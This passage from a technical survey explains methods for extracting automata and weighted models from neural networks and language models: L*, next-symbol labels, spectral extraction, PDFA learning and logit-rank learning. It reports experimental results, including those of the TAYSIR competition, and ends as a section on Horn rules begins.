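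| 2 | SRN | Regular language | 99.8% | 8 | 0% |
| 3 | GRU | Regular language | 100% | 9 | 0% |
| 4 | GRU | Regular language | 99.9% | 5 | 0% |
| 5 | GRU | Regular language | 100% | 5 | 0% |
| 6 | LSTM | Regular language | 99.7% | 18 | 0.002% |
| 7 | Transformer | Regular language | 100% | 2 | 0% |
| 8 | GRU | Proteins | 73.0% | No structure found | 32.7% |
| 9 | SRN | Context-free language | 63.9% | About 200 (limit) | 0.7% |
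| 10 | GRU | Context-free language | 64.7% | About 1,500 (limit) | 1.5% |
| 11 | LSTM | Proteins | 59.8% | About 500 (limit) | 0.8% |

Five of the networks, including the transformer, matched automata with two to nine states on the whole test set, but for one of them, stronger testing replaced the eight-state automaton with a ten-state one. The 18-state automaton for task 6 disagreed with the network on only 0.002 percent of the test words, yet stronger testing found many counterexamples and made it much larger. Muškardin and colleagues suspect that the network had learned a regular language imperfectly, which fits the organizers' account of its training. The extra states could hardly have improved the score, because the test set contained almost no words on which they change the automaton's output.

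On Task 1, an automaton with 200 states disagreed with the network on about 12 percent of the test words, and one with 7,708 states still disagreed on 7.5 percent. (The team's report gives these rates as 0.12 and 0.075 percent, but the organizers' results show that the figures are fractions, not percentages.) The larger automaton agreed with the network on all 10,000 validation words, but L* had already used those words to check equivalence and corrected any disagreement on them.

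Muškardin and colleagues thought this network might behave like a context-free language that no DFA can capture. But the organizers had trained it on a regular language, and it classified 99.8 percent of its test words correctly, so the DFA for that language would probably have matched the network much better than the extracted one. Each counterexample makes L* fit one more detail of the network's behavior, and L* has no mechanism for favoring a simple rule that is nearly right.

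For task 8, the winning team found no meaningful structure. Learning went on practically without end, and stopping it at different points did not improve the accuracy. The next two teams and the organizers' baseline had identical error rates of 32.7 percent, probably because their models gave every protein the same answer. The winning team's model classified only about one more protein in 4,800 correctly.

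The network in task 11 was trained on the same protein data, but an automaton of about 500 states reproduced more than 99 percent of its classifications. This network classified only 60 percent of proteins correctly, compared with 73 percent for the network in task 8, which was harder to describe with an automaton. An accurate extraction can therefore describe a network that has learned very little.

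The rankings are weaker evidence about extraction than these results. In tasks 2 to 7, the three leading teams had almost no errors, so memory use decided their order. Most of the measured memory was fixed overhead that depended on software library versions. Eyraud and colleagues also wrote their report without knowing how the participants' methods worked, so they could not say whether testing had beaten other approaches.

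In the second track, the networks return numbers between 0 and 1, and L* would treat every slightly different number as a separate output. Muškardin and colleagues therefore sorted the outputs for the validation data, split them into groups with the same number of outputs and represented each group by its mean. This makes the groups narrower where outputs are more common. In their example, nine outputs form three groups with ranges of 0.01 to 0.02, 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.7 to 0.95, and means of 0.015, 0.45 and about 0.83. A new output of 0.3 counts as 0.45, the nearest mean.

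The learner can treat the groups as the outputs of a Moore machine, which predicts the mean of the group it reaches. More groups allow finer predictions, but learning then takes more computation. The team used 10 to 200 groups and obtained machines with 55 to 1,412 states.

The team won nine of the ten tasks in this track. It reported mean squared errors below one millionth, but every team's errors were so small that the organizers had to scale them up to make them count. A comparison with the organizers' baseline is more informative. On task 4, the team's error was less than 0.01 percent of the baseline's. On task 10, where the network was a transformer with eight blocks, even the largest machine had an error 72 percent as large as the baseline's.

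## Extracting the set of strings a language model can produce

The networks in the earlier experiments mostly classified strings, so running the network answered a membership query. A language model generates strings by assigning a probability, after each prefix, to every symbol in its vocabulary and to an end marker. A program draws one according to these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and repeats this until it draws the end marker. This process doesn't classify the string as accepted or rejected. Accepting every string with a nonzero probability would accept all strings, because the softmax function that computes the probabilities never returns exactly zero.

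### How truncation defines a set of strings

Programs often avoid drawing from the full distribution, because even a small chance of a bad symbol at each step adds up over a long text. They first apply a truncation rule, which removes unlikely symbols:

- Top-k keeps the k most likely symbols.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of symbols whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p keeps every symbol that is at least p times as likely as the most likely one.

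Suppose a language model trained on the gatekeeper's strings is given the prefix 00. It assigns a probability of 74 percent to 1, 25 percent to the end marker and 1 percent to another 0. Min-p with p = 0.05 removes everything below 3.7 percent, including the 0. Top-p with p = 0.9 also removes the 0, because the other two options add up to 99 percent. Top-k with k = 3 keeps it, so the model can produce 000.

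Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026), in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, call the set of strings that remain possible after truncation the truncated support. A string belongs to it if truncation keeps each symbol, given the symbols before it, and keeps the end marker after the whole string. A transformer computes the probabilities after every prefix in a single run, so a membership query takes only one run. The result depends on both the network and the truncation rule, so an extracted automaton describes the two together.

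### Next-symbol labels

The same run also gives the next-symbol labels for every prefix x of the string. These labels indicate whether x is in the language L and, for each symbol σ, whether L contains a word that begins with xσ.

Take the language of balanced round and curly brackets nested at most two deep. The string `({})` has these labels:

| Prefix | Can end | `(` next | `)` next | `{` next | `}` next |
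|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| `(` | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| `({` | no | no | no | no | yes |
| `({}` | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| `({})` | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

A hypothesis counts as correct on this string only if it predicts all 25 labels.

Taking the labels from the truncation rule assumes that generation can always finish, but it can get stuck. In *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026) restricted GPT-2 to numbers that start with "0." and kept only its 200 most likely tokens at each step. After 0.7, neither a digit nor the end marker was among those tokens, so generation could not continue or end. The rule therefore allows a 7 after "0." even though the model cannot produce any number that begins with 0.7. Such dead ends had a total probability of about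 43 percent. Iturbide and colleagues remove them with a procedure that backs up one symbol whenever it gets stuck and bans the symbol that led there. Bhattamishra and colleagues assume that generation ends with probability 1, in which case the labels from the truncation rule match what the model can produce.

### Why positive strings are enough

Without labels, the strings a model produces cannot rule out a hypothesis that accepts too many strings. For example, if the target language contains only words made of 1s, a hypothesis that accepts every binary word is consistent with all the examples. Labels rule it out immediately by showing that a 0 cannot come first.

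Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that this works for any two different minimal DFAs, provided the target accepts at least one word. Let z be a word on which the hypothesis and the target disagree. If the target accepts z, then z is already a positive string that exposes the error. If the target rejects z, there are two possibilities:

- The target accepts some longer word that begins with z. The labels of that word show that it could not have ended at z, where the hypothesis accepts.
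- The target accepts no word that begins with z. Some symbol in z was then the first to make acceptance impossible. The part of z before that symbol still begins some accepted word, and that word's labels show that the symbol cannot come next. The hypothesis allows the symbol, because it accepts z.

For example, the first gatekeeper hypothesis accepts every word, including 0001, even though no word that begins with 000 can be accepted. The accepted word 00 is enough to expose this error because its last labels rule out another 0. Ordinary L* had to receive the rejected word 000 from the teacher.

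A finite set of labeled positive strings can therefore identify the target among all DFAs with at most n states. The proof uses one string for each wrong DFA, which is probably far more than necessary.

The labels also carry more information than identification requires. Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, study a learner that sees the words of a language one at a time, guesses the language after each, and must eventually settle on the right one for good. With k symbols, next-symbol labels can mark a prefix in 2ᵏ⁺¹ ways, but they show that k + 1 different marks are enough for any countable collection of languages, and two are enough if the languages are all regular and infinite. However, someone has to design these marks for the particular collection, whereas a language model supplies next-symbol labels as a by-product.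 The result also mostly leaves aside how much computation the learner needs.

### Why learning is still hard

Next-symbol labels can greatly reduce the number of queries a learner needs. The six-digit lock could take 999,999 ordinary membership queries, but six are enough if each answer includes the labels. The labels of the empty word reveal the first digit, the labels of that digit reveal the second, and so on.

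But the labels don't help in general. Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade (2025) proved this in *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting*, using a construction that makes almost all of the labels useless. The construction turns any DFA A that accepts only words of N bits into a new DFA for words of N + 1 bits. The new DFA accepts a word if its last bit is 1 or if A accepts its first N bits. It has at most N + 1 more states than A.

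Until the word has N bits, either bit can come next and the word cannot end, whatever A does. After N bits, a 1 can always come next, but a 0 can come next only if A accepts those N bits. The label for that 0 is the only one that depends on A. With N = 4, a five-bit word has 18 labels, and 17 of them are the same for every accepted word that ends in 1.

Anyone with ordinary labeled examples for A can therefore turn them into positive examples with next-symbol labels. For example, if A rejects 1000, the new example is 10001, with a label showing that 0 cannot follow 1000. A learner that efficiently predicted the labels of such words would also predict whether A accepts a string, which Kearns and Valiant showed to be as hard as breaking RSA.

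Membership queries alone don't solve the problem either. A lock that opens whenever the last 20 bits match its code has a DFA with only 21 states. Any prefix can be extended to one that opens the lock, so every next-symbol label is "yes". A 100-bit query tests at most 81 of the about one million possible codes, and each extra bit in the code doubles the number of possible codes.

These are worst-case results. *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* (2026) proves that randomly generated automata can be learned in polynomial time with much less information per word, though the proof uses far too many examples for practical use.

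### Turning a wrong label into a counterexample

A language model can do something that the teacher in L* cannot, which is to continue any prefix that it allows. Bhattamishra and colleagues use this in an extension of L* that they call L*-NSP, for next symbol prediction. It works as follows:

1. Generate a sample of strings from the model and record their labels.
2. Build a first hypothesis with membership queries, as in L*.
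3. Find a string in the sample with a label that the hypothesis predicts wrongly, and let x be the first prefix where this happens.
4. Convert the wrong label into a word that the hypothesis and the model classify differently.
5. Use this word to add a state and a suffix, as in L*, then return to step 3. Stop when the hypothesis predicts every label in the sample.

The conversion in step 4 depends on which label is wrong:

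- If the hypothesis is wrong about whether the string can end at x, then x is already a counterexample.
- If the hypothesis allows a symbol σ after x and the model does not, the algorithm follows the hypothesis from xσ along the shortest path to an accepting state. The hypothesis accepts the resulting word, but the model cannot produce it.
- If the model allows σ after x and the hypothesis does not, the algorithm has the model continue from xσ until the string can end. The model can produce the resulting word, but the hypothesis rejects it.

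Only the last conversion needs generation. Finding a valid continuation with membership queries alone could take exponentially many queries, as the 20-bit lock shows.

The bracket language above uses both kinds of continuation. The first hypothesis has two states, one for complete strings and one for everything else, and a `)` leads from the second back to the first. This hypothesis wrongly allows `)` as the first symbol. The shortest path from there to acceptance adds another `)`, giving `))`, which the model cannot produce.

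This counterexample adds the suffix `)` and a rejecting state that the automaton can never leave. The new hypothesis sends `{` to that state too, because neither `{` nor `{)` is a complete string. The labels show that `{` can come first, so the algorithm has the model continue from it. The model might return `{}`, and the algorithm then gives `{` its own state. Four more such corrections complete the automaton, which has one state for each of the seven combinations of open brackets and one for strings that no continuation can complete.

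The process ends if the truncated support is regular, for the same reason that L* does. If the sample is large enough, the result has a PAC guarantee. Under this guarantee, a single wrong label makes the DFA wrong about the whole string.

The algorithm tests all its hypotheses on the same sample, so the union bound has to cover every DFA with up to n states. For a DFA with 86 states and 8 symbols, the largest in the experiments below, a standard calculation with ε = δ = 0.01 gives a sample size of about 313,000 strings, but about 100 were enough in practice.

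In this guarantee, D is the language model's own distribution, so the analyst doesn't have to invent one or decide which rejected strings matter.

### Results on small transformers

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained 8-layer transformers to generate strings from 11 regular languages: six of the Tomita grammars, Parity and four bracket languages with limited depth. The DFAs for these languages have between 2 and 86 states. The truncation rule was min-p with p = 0.05. The table shows the average number of states extracted over ten runs for six of the languages.

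| Language | Intended DFA | From 10 strings | From 100 strings | From 1,000 strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, 2 types, depth 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Brackets, 2 types, depth 4 | 32 | 21 | 32 | 32 |
| Brackets, 3 types, depth 3 | 41 | 32.5 | 41 | 41 |
| Brackets, 4 types, depth 3 | 86 | 37.4 | 85.6 | 86 |
| Even numbers of 0s and of 1s | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Parity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 18.3 |

With 100 strings, the DFAs for the bracket languages predicted the labels almost perfectly. For these languages, 83 to 99 percent of the corrections came from symbols that the model allowed but the hypothesis did not.

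With only one verdict per string, plain L* failed to recover the three bracket languages in the comparison, even with 1,000 strings. The strings came from the untruncated model, and about 99.5 percent of them were in the truncated support, so L* almost never saw a rejected string. The comparison shows that the labels are informative, which is all Bhattamishra and colleagues claim for it, but it leaves open whether L*-NSP beats L* with well-chosen tests. They did not try methods such as Random-W, which can reach rejected strings without labels.

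The Parity model could produce strings with an even number of 1s, although all 1,000 strings it generated had an odd number. One extraction from 1,000 strings took ten seconds and returned a DFA with 26 states, while the correct DFA has two. A program then compared the two DFAs and listed 1,000 strings on which they differed, in 16 seconds. The model was wrong on 987 of them. For example, it could produce 001 followed by nine 0s and then 10, a string with two 1s. The extraction exposed these errors because the labels also cover symbols that the model could have chosen but didn't.

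This success depended on the number of strings sampled. With 10 or 100 strings, every run returned the two-state machine that the model should have learned, and so missed the model's errors. With 1,000 strings, seven of the ten runs found errors.

Imperfectly trained models for other languages had similar faults. One model for the smallest bracket language could produce eight matched pairs in a row followed by an extra closing bracket, and its extracted DFA had 189 states instead of 8. Longer training removed these errors for every language except Parity.

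### Results on prompted language models

Bhattamishra and colleagues also applied the method to two general-purpose language models from Meta with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. These models read and write individual bytes, which avoids a large vocabulary of word fragments. The researchers prompted the models with a description of a language and a few examples, and restricted the output to the relevant symbols and a newline as the end marker. They used top-p truncation with p = 0.9.

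They extracted each DFA from 100 strings and tested it on 1,000 new ones. The percentages show how often a DFA predicted every label in a string correctly. For comparison, the table includes the DFA of the language in the prompt.

| Language in the prompt | 1B: states | 1B: extracted DFA | 1B: intended DFA | 7B: states | 7B: extracted DFA | 7B: intended DFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitions of 10 | 10 | 100% | 0% | 3 | 100% | 100% |
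| No 000 (gatekeeper) | 7 | 99.5% | 0% | 35 | 99.6% | 0% |
| 0s, 1s, 0s, 1s | 61 | 99.8% | 72.1% | 128 | 96.4% | 76.6% |
| Parity | 31 | 99.2% | 0% | 39 | 98.1% | 2.7% |
| Brackets, 1 type, depth 4 | 53 | 94.0% | 22.9% | 99 | 97.8% | 73.3% |

The extracted DFAs describe the models much better than the instructions do. But a score of 0 percent for the intended DFA doesn't mean that the model ignored the prompt. For repetitions of 10, the DFA extracted from the smaller model differs from the intended one on only two strings. Every string starts with the empty prefix, so a single wrong label there reduces the score to zero.

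Comparing the two extracted DFAs also showed how the models differ. The smaller model tended to allow invalid strings, such as ones with one or two unclosed brackets. The larger model tended to leave out valid strings, such as 00000 when the pattern was a block of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of which may be empty.

For the smaller model, raising the truncation parameter p from 0.9 to 0.95 increased the number of wrong strings for repetitions of 10 from two to more than 500. A guarantee about the extracted DFA therefore no longer applies if the sampling settings change.

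Iturbide and colleagues found that settings had a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model. When prompted for a number between −1 and 1, the model with its default truncation assigned zero probability to negative numbers, at least among the short outputs they explored. To learn DFAs from models in this family, they used L* with random tests instead of next-symbol labels, and drew half of the test strings from a DFA for correctly formatted numbers.

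### Where the method becomes too slow

L*-NSP works best on models that have learned a simple language well. Bhattamishra and colleagues observe that poorly trained models typically correspond to DFAs with thousands of states. Their program reached about 1,000 states and then slowed so much that some runs did not finish within a day.

The prompted models showed this on brackets of two types with depth 4. Fewer than 30 percent of the 7-billion-parameter model's strings were correct, compared with over 90 percent when there was only one type of bracket. The algorithm's DFA grew past 1,000 states without matching its sample. An intermediate DFA with about 384 states correctly predicted all the labels for only about 64 percent of new strings.

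Filling the table takes most of the time. Batching the queries would help, but their number would still grow in proportion to vocabulary size, so a model with tens of thousands of tokens would need far more queries than these small languages do.

Most language models can write the same text as several token sequences, and may allow one sequence but not another. An extracted DFA describes token sequences, so an analyst cannot simply read it as a description of the text.

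The truncated support of a large model may not be regular. If it isn't, the guarantee doesn't apply, and a continuation might never reach a point where it can end. Bhattamishra and colleagues never saw this happen in their experiments.

Bhattamishra (2026), in *Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models*, suggests training an automaton with gradient descent on strings and labels from the language model. This would give up the guarantee but might produce automata with many more states. Bhattamishra also questions how anyone would use a faithful DFA of a modern language model, which would probably have millions of states. It would be too large for a person to read, though a program could still search it for forbidden strings.

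## Extracting next-symbol probabilities

Two language models can have the same truncated support even if one generates a forbidden string half the time and the other generates it once in a million times. To capture this difference, a learner has to extract the probabilities too, so its target is a distribution over words instead of a set of words.

### Probabilistic and weighted automata

A probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA) has the states and transitions of a DFA, but each state has a probability for every next symbol and for the end marker instead of an accept or reject label. The probabilities in each state add up to 1. For example, a PDFA might have two states, Calm and Alert, and start in Calm. A 0 always leads to Alert and a 1 to Calm. In Calm, the probabilities are 0.2 for a 0, 0.5 for a 1 and 0.3 for ending. In Alert, they are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The probability of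 the word 01 is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.048.

A weighted automaton can follow several transitions for the same symbol at once. It keeps one number per state, and each symbol multiplies this list of numbers by a matrix. Eyraud and colleagues give an example with two states and the symbols a and b, which starts in state 1:

| From | a, to state 1 | a, to state 2 | b, to state 1 | b, to state 2 | End |
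|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| State 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

After an a, the weights of the two states are 1/2 and 1/6. Only state 2 can end the word, so the word a has probability 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/24. Dividing the weights by their sum gives the chance of being in each state, here 3/4 and 1/4. These chances become 2/3 and 1/3 after aa, then 12/19 and 7/19 after aaa, and each further a changes them. The two-state automaton therefore has infinitely many next-symbol distributions, so no PDFA can reproduce it exactly.

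### The Hankel matrix

The Hankel matrix of a distribution resembles the observation table of L*. It has a row for every prefix and a column for every suffix, and each entry is the probability of the combined word. This is a corner of the matrix for the Calm–Alert automaton:

| Prefix | ε | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.300 | 0.020 | 0.150 |
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.010 | 0.075 |

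The row of 1 is half the row of ε, because a 1 has probability 0.5 and leads back to Calm. The row of 0 is not a multiple of the row of ε, because a 0 leads to Alert. Every other row of the infinite matrix is a multiple of one of these two. The matrix therefore has rank 2, the smallest number of rows that can be scaled and added to form all the others.

In the weighted automaton above, the rows of a, aa, aaa and so on are not multiples of one another, but the rank is still 2 because every row is a linear combination of the same two rows. For example, the row of aa is three quarters of the row of a minus one eighth of the row of ε. In general, the rank is finite exactly when some weighted automaton computes the function, a result that *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2020) traces to work from the early 1970s. The rank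 also equals the number of states in the smallest such automaton. The Myhill–Nerode theorem is similar but uses the number of distinct rows instead of the number of linearly independent ones.

### Spectral extraction

Spectral methods recover a weighted automaton by factoring part of the Hankel matrix. Rémi Eyraud and Stéphane Ayache developed a version for neural networks that treats the network as a black box:

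1. Use the network to generate a set of prefixes and a set of suffixes.
2. Run the network on every combination to fill a matrix H. For each symbol σ, fill another matrix H_σ in which σ stands between the prefix and the suffix.
3. Choose a number of states r and factor H into two thinner matrices, so that H ≈ PS. P has r columns and S has r rows.
4. Compute the transition matrix for each symbol as P⁺H_σS⁺, where ⁺ denotes a pseudoinverse, which stands in for the inverse of a matrix that is not square.

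In the exact case, P contains the weights of the states after each prefix, and S contains the probability of each suffix from each state. Inserting σ between a prefix and a suffix applies its transition matrix E_σ, so H_σ = PE_σS. Step 4 solves this equation for E_σ.

This method has no equivalence queries, so no counterexample corrects a poor choice of prefixes, suffixes or r, all of which the analyst chooses in advance. The resulting weights can be negative or fail to add up to 1, even when the network's probabilities are correct. The organizers of the TAYSIR competition used this method as their baseline for the networks with numerical outputs.

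### Treating similar distributions as equal

L* needs a finite set of possible answers, but a recurrent network may give a slightly different distribution after every history. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) therefore treats two rows of the observation table as equal if no entry differs by more than a tolerance t, usually 0.1. Each cell contains the probability of the last symbol given everything before it, because the probability of a whole word would be close to zero for any long word, so all long words would look alike.

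The difficulty is that this kind of equality is not transitive. The weighted automaton above gives these distributions after three histories:

| History | a next | b next | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.563 | 0.375 | 0.063 |
| aa | 0.528 | 0.389 | 0.083 |
| bb | 0.458 | 0.417 | 0.125 |

With t = 0.1, a counts as equal to aa, and aa as equal to bb, but a does not count as equal to bb, because their first entries differ by 0.104. The learner could put aa in a state with a or in a state with bb, and nothing in the table favors either choice. Grouping all histories linked by a chain of small differences would be worse, since a long chain can connect very different distributions. The automaton must also be deterministic, so histories in the same state must lead to the same state on each symbol. Similarity alone does not ensure this.

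Weiss and colleagues solve this by first forming rough groups of similar rows, then splitting any group whose members lead to different groups on the same symbol. Next, they split the groups until all members of each are within t of one another. This can make the automaton nondeterministic again, so they repeat the first kind of split. Repeating it keeps the members of each group within t of one another, because it only divides the groups further. But the number of states depends on how the procedure forms the groups, so a large automaton is weaker evidence of complicated behavior than it is with L*.

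To answer equivalence queries, the procedure samples words from both the network and the hypothesis and compares the two after every prefix. An analyst can stop the procedure at any time, and the PDFA will still be within t of the network on every prefix in the table.

An additive tolerance works better for average behavior than for rare behavior. With t = 0.1, a state that never produces a forbidden symbol can count as equal to one that produces it 9 percent of the time. In most of their experiments, Weiss and colleagues also left a history out of the table if its last symbol had a probability below 1 percent. This keeps the learner from exploring accidental small probabilities, but it could hide a response to a trigger that the model would almost never write.

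### Results on synthetic and real data

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on two-layer LSTMs. For each network trained on a probabilistic version of one of the seven Tomita grammars, it recovered a PDFA with the right structure in about a minute. They also compared the method with spectral extraction and n-grams, which predict the next symbol from a fixed number of preceding symbols, here up to five. The error in the table is the share of positions at which the extracted model's most likely next symbol differs from the network's. For spectral extraction and n-grams, the table gives the lowest error among all the sizes tested.

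| Training data | Symbols | PDFA: error | PDFA: states | Spectral: error | Spectral: states | n-gram: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle of 9 states | 2 | 0% | 9 | 0% | 80 | 12.9% |
| Cycle of 5 states | 5 | 0% | 5 | 0.2% | 49 | 12.0% |
| Hidden Markov model | 20 | 9.3% | 152 | 31.9% | 12 | 33.7% |
| Natural language | 33 | 30.1% | 4,999 | 45.3% | 450 | 9.9% |
| Software | 60 | 59.3% | 5,000 | 70.5% | 17 | 28.5% |
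| Biological sequences | 20 | 65.1% | 4,987 | 84.5% | 42 | 34.8% |

On the cycles, the PDFA had exactly the intended states. An n-gram cannot track a position in a cycle indefinitely, because it uses only the symbols in its window. The best spectral models had many more states than the smallest weighted automaton for the intended distribution, which has at most nine states for the first cycle and at most five for the second.

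The last three PDFAs are poor descriptions of their networks. The learner stopped at its limit of 5,000 prefixes without passing an equivalence query, and almost every prefix had become a separate state. N-grams, which are tables of recent symbols, did much better on these networks, and on six of the ten networks of this kind overall. Weiss and colleagues attribute this to the strong local patterns in such data. The n-grams had the advantage of five million samples from each network, and their tables were much larger than the PDFAs, with more than 100,000 entries for the software and biological data.

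The result also depends on t. For the network trained on data from the hidden Markov model, the learner with t = 0.1 accepted a single-state PDFA with an error of 37.6 percent. The result in the table required t = 0.05.

### From tolerance to congruence

A congruence avoids the problem with transitivity. The analyst first divides the possible distributions into classes, for example by rounding each probability down to a multiple of 0.1. Two histories are then congruent if their next-symbol distributions fall into the same class after every continuation. This relation is transitive, and appending the same symbol to two congruent histories keeps them congruent. Each class of histories can therefore serve as a state, as in the Myhill–Nerode theorem, and histories with different rows again must belong to different states.

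Franz Mayr and coauthors took this approach in 2023, using a congruence on distributions to learn a PDFA from a language model, as Bhattamishra and colleagues describe. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine develop the theory in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024). They define when a language model is regular with respect to a congruence and give a query algorithm that finds the automaton of classes whenever the model is regular. They also prove that regularity coincides with a second notion, recognizability, if the relation is a congruence, but not in general for other relations, such as tolerances.

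Rounding also has a drawback, because it can separate two nearly equal probabilities that lie on opposite sides of a boundary. In the weighted automaton above, the distributions after a and aa are the same when rounded down to tenths. But the probability of ending is 0.208 after ab and 0.196 after aab. These round down to 0.2 and 0.1, so a and aa must be different states, even though the two probabilities differ by only 0.012. Weiss and colleagues considered rounding but rejected it for this reason. Omlin and Giles's grid over hidden states had a similar problem when its lines were badly placed.

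When a program constrains a language model to write only digits, every other symbol has probability zero, and the model's predictions after such a symbol no longer matter. A learner that still compared these predictions could separate histories that are indistinguishable in actual use. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024) defines a congruence that handles zero probabilities and leads to a PDFA without impossible transitions. The paper's learning algorithm, tried on GPT-2, is meant for studying the statistical properties of language model output under such constraints.

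### Low logit rank

All these methods look for a small number of states or a low rank in the probabilities themselves. Neither is realistic for large language models. If we sample a few thousand passages, a long continuation that is plausible after one of them is almost impossible after the others. In a matrix of probabilities with a row for each passage and a column for each continuation, the rows hardly overlap, so no row is a linear combination of the rest.

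Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, look instead for the structure in logits, the numbers that softmax turns into probabilities. They define the logit of a symbol as its log-probability minus the average log-probability over all symbols. For a chosen set of histories and a chosen set of futures, the logit matrix has a row for each history and a column for each pair of a future and a next symbol. The entry for history h, future f and symbol z is the logit of z after h followed by f. A model has logit rank d if this matrix has rank at most d for every choice of histories and futures.

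They prove that the low-rank models are exactly those that a simple recurrent model can express. Its state x is a list of d numbers. At each step, it draws the next symbol z from softmax(Bx) and then changes the state to A_z x. The matrices B and A_z may depend on the position. The update is the same as in a weighted automaton, but the softmax ensures valid probabilities whatever the numbers in Bx are.

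### Evidence from real language models

Golowich and colleagues computed logit matrices for five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters: two sizes of OLMo and one model each from the Llama, Gemma and Mamba families. The largest matrices had about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia, with 50 likely next tokens for each future. The i-th singular value, which measures how much the i-th dimension contributes, was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α slightly above 1/2 for most models.

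If α is above 1/2, a fixed rank is enough for a given relative error, however large the matrix becomes, but if α is below 1/2, the rank needed for a small error grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. An untrained version of the smaller OLMo model had an α of about 0.37, so the low rank results from training and not from the architecture alone.

The margin is narrow, however. For the larger OLMo model, α was about 0.536, and the bound on the relative error falls with rank r only as r^(−0.036), so halving it would take a rank more than 200 million times larger. Golowich and colleagues also observe that α tends to fall slightly as the matrices grow. The claim about the full matrix, which covers all possible histories and futures, is an extrapolation from comparatively tiny samples.

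A generation experiment gives more direct evidence that the structure is useful. Golowich and colleagues expressed the logits of a target prompt as a combination of the logits of 40,000 other histories, then generated 15 tokens using only the model's outputs on those histories. The generated text was closer to the real model's than text from the same model limited to the last five tokens. This was true even when the other histories were random sequences of tokens, although the text was less natural. However, finding the combination required querying the target prompt beforehand.

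### Why learning needs queries

A model with low logit rank can still be hard to learn from samples of its output. Suppose a model writes 100 random bits and then a final bit that gives the parity of a secret subset of them, but is wrong 10 percent of the time. The logit rank is at most 2, because the state only has to record whether the number of 1s in the subset so far is even or odd. But finding the subset from samples is the noisy parity problem, which researchers believe is intractable and use as a basis for encryption. An efficient learner for low-rank models that used only samples would solve this problem.

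With queries, the problem is easy. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) assume a logit oracle, which takes any sequence and returns the log-probability of every possible next symbol. In the parity example, the learner can ask about 100 zeros and then change one bit at a time. The answer changes exactly when that bit is in the subset, so 101 queries reveal the subset. Some commercial interfaces provide this kind of access, while others only return sampled tokens. It is an open question whether samples drawn after chosen prefixes would be enough for efficient learning in general.

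### The learning theorem

The algorithm in the second paper, from December 2025, resembles L*. For each position, it keeps a set of histories and a set of futures, which correspond to access words and test suffixes. It predicts the logits after a new history by combining those of the stored histories, then samples text from the model to check its predictions. If a prediction is wrong, the algorithm adds the future that exposed the error to its set and starts again. It stops for a reason similar to that of L*. Each added future contributes a new direction in a space of d dimensions, so the algorithm can restart only about d times per position, ignoring logarithmic factors.

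Repeatedly combining histories can make the coefficients grow exponentially with the length of the text. The algorithm keeps them all small by solving a linear program at each step.

The theorem covers models that have logit rank d only approximately, as long as the average error of the approximation is small enough. With high probability, the algorithm then learns a distribution within total variation distance ε of the model's. This means that the two distributions differ by at most ε in the probability they give to any set of strings. For texts of T tokens and a vocabulary of k symbols, the number of queries is, up to logarithmic factors,

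T¹³ × d⁴ × k⁴ / ε⁴.

The running time is polynomial in this number, but the formula is not a practical estimate. For ten-bit words with d = 10 and ε = 0.1, it gives more than 10²² queries, although only 1,024 such words exist.

The theorem also requires a much better approximation than Golowich and colleagues measured. The average error must be below about d^(−9.5), and smaller still for long texts and large vocabularies. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the error fell only as d^(−0.1), so multiplying the rank d by a thousand would only halve it. They acknowledge this gap and ask whether the dependence on d is necessary. For now, the theorem covers an idealized language model, though a more realistic one than the hidden Markov models in earlier theorems of this kind.

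Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version of the algorithm on an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The result, with rank 4,000, produced readable sentences such as "Once upon a time, there was a big house, where a family lived".

### A distribution without a readable rule

Learning a model's distribution helps a lot with imitating the model but less with specifying it. The learned model consists of stored histories, futures and logits, and generating each token requires solving a linear program. Rewriting a low-rank model as the recurrent model above would not make it more readable. With rank 500 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the matrices A_z alone would contain 25 billion numbers, several times the parameter count of the larger OLMo model.

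The state of a low-rank model is also a list of real numbers that can take infinitely many values, so a program cannot visit the states one by one as it can with a PDFA. For the nine-state cycle, an analyst can draw the extracted automaton and calculate exactly how often it produces any given pattern. An analyst can use a low-rank model to sample text and compute the probability of a string, but the original network could already do both. The guarantee also does not cover rare behavior. With ε = 0.01, the learned model could assign probability zero to a forbidden string that the network generates once in every 200 texts.

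## Extracting logical rules instead of automata

Many networks, such as those that assess loan applications or classify small images, receive a fixed list of features instead of a sequence. If every feature is true or false and the network outputs yes or no, a logical formula can describe its behavior. The learner can use the same two kinds of query as before, but about combinations of features instead of words.

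### Horn rules

A Horn rule either requires one feature to be true whenever certain others are all true, or forbids certain features from all being true at once. A Horn formula is a set of such rules, and it accepts the inputs that obey all of them.

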